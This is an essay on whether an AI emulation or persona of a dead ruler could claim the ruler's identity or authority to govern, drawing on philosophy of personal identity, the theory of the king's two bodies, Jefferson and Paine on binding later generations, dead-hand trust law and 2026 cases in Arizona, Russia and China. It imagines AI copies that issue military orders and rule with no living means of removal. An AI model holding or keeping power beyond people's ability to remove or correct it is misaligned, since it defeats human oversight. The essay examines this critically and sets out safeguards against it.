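A persona has a much weaker claim to be the ruler than an emulation does. Its account of the ruler's childhood comes from a memoir, perhaps a ghostwritten one. The memoir connects the persona to the real childhood, but there are far too few such links to make it the ruler, because most of what a ruler remembers on an ordinary day is never written down. The persona is more like a well-prepared actor, and a preference model preserves even less of the ruler.

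An emulation that recovers about half of the ruler's memories falls between these cases. Parfit argued that the question of identity may have no answer here. He compared it to a club that closes and reopens years later with the same name and some of the same members. Someone could know all of this and still ask whether it was the same club, but there would be no further fact to discover. This is awkward for a government, which needs to know whether an order came from the ruler before acting on it.

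### Two copies and one war

Suppose the army and the foreign ministry each run an emulation made from the same excellent scan of the ruler. For three years, generals brief one and diplomats brief the other. When the river moves, the army's emulation orders troops to retake the strip of farmland, and the foreign ministry's forbids it. Both remember the ruler's childhood and know the ruler's secrets, and each sincerely believes that it is the ruler. Neither has to be faulty, since the living ruler might have reached either opinion after three years of the same briefings.

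If the army's emulation of a ruler orders an attack and the foreign ministry's emulation forbids it, the two can't both be the ruler. If each were the same person as the ruler, they would be the same person as each other, and one person would have both ordered the attack and forbidden it. Bernard Williams raised this problem in the 1950s with a man called Charles who wakes up with the memories of Guy Fawkes. The same could happen to Charles's brother Robert. If the memories made each of them Guy Fawkes, Guy Fawkes would be in two places at once.

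Many defenders of psychological continuity therefore add that a person continues as one candidate only if no other candidate is equally good. The table shows what each view implies.

| | One emulation | Two emulations | A persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bodily view | Not the ruler | Neither is the ruler | Not the ruler |
| Psychological continuity, one candidate only | The ruler | Neither is the ruler | Not the ruler |
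| Parfit's view | Has what matters in survival | Both have it | Has very little of it |

Under the condition, the army's emulation was the ruler while it was the only one running, but the ruler ceased to exist when a technician at the foreign ministry started the other one. This is odd because nothing had happened to the army's emulation, which may not have known that the other was running.

Parfit instead concluded that what matters is mental connection, not identity, and that someone can have that connection with two future people at once. He imagined surgeons moving each half of his brain into a different body. If only one half had survived the operation, he would have counted that as surviving, so it would be strange to call it death just because both halves survived.

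Parfit's view might comfort a dying ruler, but it is less help to a brigade commander who receives conflicting orders from two emulations of that ruler. On his view, there is no hidden fact about which order came from the ruler. The regime would have to adopt a rule, for instance that the emulation it started first decides. The commander would then be obeying the holder of a position that the rule created, and wouldn't need to settle whether that emulation was the ruler.

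### An office outlives its holder

Monarchies have long had a theory of how authority survives a ruler's death, and it doesn't require the ruler to survive. The historian Ernst Kantorowicz traced it in *The King's Two Bodies* (1957). Lawyers in Elizabethan England held that a king had a natural body, which could be young, ill or foolish and would die, and a "body politic", the government itself, which had none of these weaknesses. In one case they decided that a lease Edward VI had granted as a child was valid, because the king's body politic is never under age. When a king died, the body politic passed at once to the next king, so there was always someone on the throne.

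Kantorowicz also describes the French custom of making a lifelike effigy of a dead king. After Francis I died in 1547, attendants served meals to his effigy for days while his heir, Henry II, stayed out of sight. The effigy stood for the royal dignity, which didn't die with him. But it played no part in governing, because Henry was already king.

This theory counts against a copy's claim to rule. A copy can claim to continue the ruler's memories, temper and voice, but these belong to the natural body, and the office will have passed to the successor by the time anyone switches the copy on. In 1642 the English Parliament even used the distinction between the king's person and his office against a living king, when it claimed to act with the king's authority while raising an army to fight Charles I. Officials who respected the office could defend it against a copy in much the same way.

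A ruler could change the constitution so that the copy was next in line. The law already allows companies to own property and once allowed infants to be kings, so it could probably allow a program to be president. The copy would then hold office because the law named it, so a poor likeness would have as good a claim as a perfect one. It would be the ruler's successor, and whoever could amend the constitution could name a different one.

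Appointing the copy as a deputy wouldn't get round this. A deputy's authority normally lapses when the person who granted it dies. In common-law countries this is true even of a durable power of attorney, which people sign so that a relative can act for them if they lose mental capacity. A deputy acts for someone who could, at least in principle, correct or dismiss them, and a dead person can't. An executor does act after a death, but the law limits their powers to settling the estate. In England, judges and other officials used to lose their posts when the monarch died, until Parliament passed laws to keep them in place. In both cases the continuing authority comes from the law, which living people can change.

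### Jefferson and Paine against the dead

Even a copy that lawfully held office might have no right to anyone's obedience. In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and enjoy what it produces without owning it. Jefferson reasoned that no man can burden his land with debts that outlast him, because the land would then belong to the dead. Since a generation is a collection of such people, he concluded that it can't bind the next one either.

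Jefferson then used French mortality tables to work out how long a generation's authority lasts. He calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He argued that every constitution and law should expire after that time, and that enforcing one for longer was an act of force and not of right. He thought the power to repeal laws was not enough, because factions and corruption make repeal difficult.

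David Hume had identified a weakness in this calculation forty years earlier. He remarked that humans don't replace one another all at once, as silkworms and butterflies do. People come of age and die every day, so there is no date on which one generation hands over to the next. But this objection applies to the 19-year figure, not to the principle. However generations are counted, everyone who had lived under the original ruler would eventually be dead.

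Thomas Paine made a similar case in *Rights of Man* (1791). Edmund Burke had cited an English declaration of 1689 in which Parliament submitted itself and its descendants to William and Mary and their heirs for ever. Paine replied that no generation owns those that follow, and called the presumption of governing beyond the grave "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies". He accepted that old laws can still bind the living, because the living could repeal them and choose not to, which he counted as consent.

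Under Paine's test, a copy has authority over the living only if they can switch it off. Its authority then comes from their consent, which they give by leaving it on.

### The case for binding later generations

Madison's answer to Jefferson, in February 1790, is still one of the best. He pointed out that the dead leave improvements as well as debts. When a country borrows to fight off a conquest, people born later benefit too, so it is fair that they help repay the debt. He also worried that a government with an expiry date would lose the respect that comes with age, and that a dangerous struggle would break out as the date approached. People would be less willing to invest or improve their land if all property rights might lapse.

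Later writers have added that constitutional rules often make it possible for people to govern themselves. If a government could cancel the next election, a majority that wanted to remove it would have no way to do so. A fixed election date restricts people but also gives them the power to remove a government. The usual comparison is with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until they had passed the Sirens. A constitution that protects a minority does so because the current majority can't easily remove the protection.

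Trusts have similar advantages. Someone might not leave money for a hospital unless they know the trustees won't spend it on something else. Many people benefit from universities and parks that exist only because the living kept a promise to the dead.

These arguments show that Jefferson went too far, but they don't apply well to a copy. Constitutions and trusts are useful because people can read them in advance and plan accordingly, whereas a copy's next order is as unpredictable as a living ruler's. Ulysses gave his crew one specific instruction, to keep him tied up, and didn't ask them to obey every order he might give later in the voyage. Madison's point about debts doesn't support rule by a copy either. If a ruler built the railways, later generations might owe something towards the cost, but it is hard to see how they could owe obedience on unrelated matters.

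Most constitutions can also be changed. Amending the American one requires the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, which is difficult, but Americans have done it 27 times. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would weaken a few principles, such as human dignity, but it also allows the German people to adopt a new constitution. A ruler who wanted to govern for ever would have a strong reason to leave out such provisions. Under a copy with no end date, only one person could ever bind later generations, whereas each generation under an ordinary constitution can bind the next to some extent.

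Unlike an old text, a copy could respond to new circumstances, but living judges and legislators can do that too.

### Could a copy earn the right?

The best argument that people ought to obey a copy is probably that it would govern well. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally justified if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do better than they would by deciding for themselves. People have good reason to follow a competent doctor's instructions, for example. If a copy avoided wars and famines that living politicians would have caused by mistake, the same reasoning might apply to it.

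But on this argument it doesn't matter whether the copy resembles the ruler. If another AI system governed better, people would have reason to follow that system instead.

Consent could also give a copy a right to rule. If voters elected one for five years, knowing how it worked, and could replace it afterwards, Jefferson and Paine would have little to object to, since the living would still be choosing their ruler. The serious objection is therefore to a copy that nobody can remove, and it might also apply to an immortal living dictator.

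A dictator who took power by force had no right to rule while alive, so a copy cannot inherit one, even if the copy is the same person in every sense that Locke or Parfit cared about.

An emulation might have rights other than a right to rule. If it is conscious, deleting it could be a kind of killing, and people who deposed it might owe it a duty to keep it running and give it someone to talk to. But they could do this without letting it command the army, just as former presidents keep their right to life after they lose the power to govern.

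### Dead hands in property law

Courts have dealt for centuries with people's attempts to control their families and land after death, which lawyers call dead-hand control. The traditional limit is the rule against perpetuities. Suppose a woman leaves her house to the first of her descendants to become a doctor. Her descendants might wait 300 years to find out who gets it. Under the rule, the gift is valid only if it is certain from the start that the matter will be settled within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the will took effect. If that person was a baby at the time and lives to 90, the limit is 111 years at most. The gift would fail because the first doctor might come along after that.

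Many places have since relaxed the rule. Florida allows trusts to last 1,000 years, and South Dakota has abolished the limit. Catanzaro (2024), in *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, argues that lawmakers did not anticipate AI when they made these reforms. A language model with enough data about a dead person could keep making decisions about their property and heirs, such as which grandchildren deserve an allowance each year. Catanzaro warns of a "Necrocracy" in which the dead keep land and wealth from the living, and urges lawmakers to reconsider the reforms.

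Whether a stricter rule would help depends on how lawmakers wrote it. The traditional rule limits how long people can wait to learn who will own something. It doesn't restrict who advises a trustee, so a living trustee who always did what the model recommended might follow the rule and still leave the dead woman in charge.

As a further safeguard, a living court can change a trust's purpose. Francis Jackson of Boston, who died in 1861, left $10,000 to build up public opinion against slavery. Slavery was abolished before the Massachusetts courts settled the will, and in 1867 the judges decided that educating freed slaves was close enough to what he had wanted. They were inferring a dead man's wishes, as a preference model would, but they did so openly, gave reasons, and had no stake in the money.

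A ruler's copy would be harder to control than a family trust. A grandson who dislikes the trust's terms can give up his allowance, but most people can't leave their country so easily. Courts also oversee trusts, and there might be no authority above a ruler's copy.

### An AI victim in an Arizona court

Few judges have had to decide how much weight to give an AI speaking as a dead person. The Arizona Court of Appeals did so on 30 September 2026. An AI likeness of Christopher Pelkey had addressed the trial judge before the judge sentenced Pelkey's killer, Gabriel Horcasitas. The appeals court upheld the manslaughter conviction but threw out the sentence. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the opinion at length.

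The state argued that the video was reliable because Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had been close to him and believed he would have said those things. The three judges replied that the video presented her imaginings as his own thoughts, erasing the "interpretive distance" between what the family believed and what the victim would have said. The video opened with a disclosure that the AI Pelkey was a recreation, but the judges wrote, "No disclaimer could cure that error." Brown (2026) points out in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* that real footage of Pelkey was acceptable.

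The sentencing judge had praised Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of the man who shot him. But Wales told a Harvard audience in October that she deliberately did not have the avatar forgive Horcasitas, because she didn't know whether her brother would have (O'Grady, 2026, *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living*). The avatar said, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives". The judge apparently took this statement of belief as a decision to forgive Horcasitas. A general could easily misread a ruler's persona in the same way, and nobody could ask the ruler what he had meant.

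*Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that Wales is prepared to read the same script herself at the new hearing. The court objected to presenting the words as her brother's. If a state treated a copy of a ruler this way, officials could still argue about what the ruler would have wanted, but they would have to do it under their own names, and the copy would lose most of its value to them.

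The decision is a narrow one, though. It concerned the fairness of one man's sentencing, and it comes from a single state's appeals court.

### Russia's ban and a statue of Lenin

Russia's ban on AI likenesses in election campaigns, which a parliamentary committee had backed, is now law. Business Magazine's *Russian Parliament Restricts Use of AI Avatars in Election Campaigns* (2026) reported the final vote in April, and www1.ru's *Presidential Administration Names AI as Key Challenge During State Duma Elections* reported that Vladimir Putin signed the law on 2 May. Campaigners need written consent to use an AI version of someone's face or voice.

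The rules for the dead seem to be stricter. While the bill was still in parliament, www1.ru's *Neuro-Zhirinovsky will not be allowed to campaign in elections* described a ban on using any image or voice of a dead person in campaign material, whether or not AI had made it. It concluded that the LDPR could no longer campaign with its digital Zhirinovsky. If the ban is that broad, the party also lost the use of his genuine recordings in campaigns, and these had been more valuable to it than the chatbot. The law doesn't appear to stop the party from running the chatbot outside campaigns or asking it for advice.

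Officials have already applied the ban to a photograph of a statue. In August 2026 the election commission of the Tyumen region objected to a Communist Party newspaper that pictured a Lenin monument the party had helped put up in the city of Tobolsk. The commission said that campaign material could not lawfully include any image of a dead person, whether a monument or a painting, according to *Коммунистам запретили гордиться мертвым вождем* (2026) in the weekly newspaper Argumenti Nedeli.

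No court ruled against the party, though some accounts might give that impression. A member of the regional commission sent the newspaper to Moscow, and the reply was that the party couldn't distribute it. The party's regional leader, Tamara Kazantseva, said there was no point in suing because they knew they would lose. The party spent 52,000 roubles printing another 20,000 copies with her picture in place of Lenin's, and promised to hand out the originals after the election. The political analyst Konstantin Kalachev called the decision formally correct but in substance a mockery. He noted that, read this way, the ban could cover almost any monument to a historical figure.

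The commission's reading also suggests that a leader couldn't avoid the ban by signing a consent form before dying, although some descriptions of the law suggest that this might work. The ban covers only election campaigns, so it wouldn't stop a copy from giving orders to ministers, and it would have no effect in a regime that had abolished elections.

### China's guidance for judges

China's Supreme People's Court took a different approach in guidance on AI disputes published on 7 September 2026, which includes a clause on using AI to "resurrect" the dead. Close relatives can sue under Article 994 of the Civil Code if someone makes or uses a dead person's digital likeness without permission and this harms the person's name, image or reputation. The guidance also sets out how victims can get an injunction. Judges can order both users and AI companies to stop before the harm spreads, a court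 official told China Youth Daily (2026).

This could help the family of someone like Zhang Xuefeng, the late admissions adviser. Shi and DiFranzo argue that people who run such a persona should let others challenge their use of the name, and a right to sue is one way to allow that.

Members of a ruler's family, however, might owe their wealth and safety to the copy, or run it themselves, and would then be unlikely to sue. It would also be hard to argue that the copy was unauthorised if the ruler had approved it. Chinese law counts grandchildren as close relatives but not great-grandchildren, so a copy that lasted a century might outlast everyone who could sue. The copy's subjects, who would have the most reason to complain, have no standing under this clause.

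### If the ruler controls the courts

The Arizona case is the only one in which judges told a government that it had relied too much on an AI version of a dead person. The state's lawyers defended the video and lost. The three judges could rule against the government because it couldn't dismiss them for doing so. A ruler who could dismiss judges would have no reason to fear a similar decision.

The Russian law made a large party reprint its newspaper, but the party was in opposition and the president had signed the law, so this shows that the state can restrain its rivals. The Chinese court lists carrying out the decisions of the Communist Party's central leadership as the first consideration behind its guidance. A court with that priority would be unlikely to order the party to switch off a copy that the party's leadership wanted to keep.

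So none of these rules would directly stop a ruler who controlled the courts. A law might still help officials guess what their colleagues would do. If the constitution plainly stated that all of a ruler's authority ends at death and that no order from a copy is valid, every officer would know that the others had read the same words. They would then share a reason to refuse the copy's orders on the first day, without waiting for a judge to rule. A ruler could repeal this provision while alive, but doing so would reveal the plan and give opponents time to organise.

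Foreign courts are also beyond a ruler's control. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court considered who could speak for Venezuela in a dispute over roughly $1.9 billion of its gold in the Bank of England. The judges held that they had to accept the British government's recognition of the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as president, although Nicolás Maduro controlled the country. A foreign government could refuse to recognise a copy as head of state, and the copy's own judges couldn't overturn that decision. But most governments eventually deal with whoever is in control, and a regime that needed no foreign money or chips could ignore the refusal.
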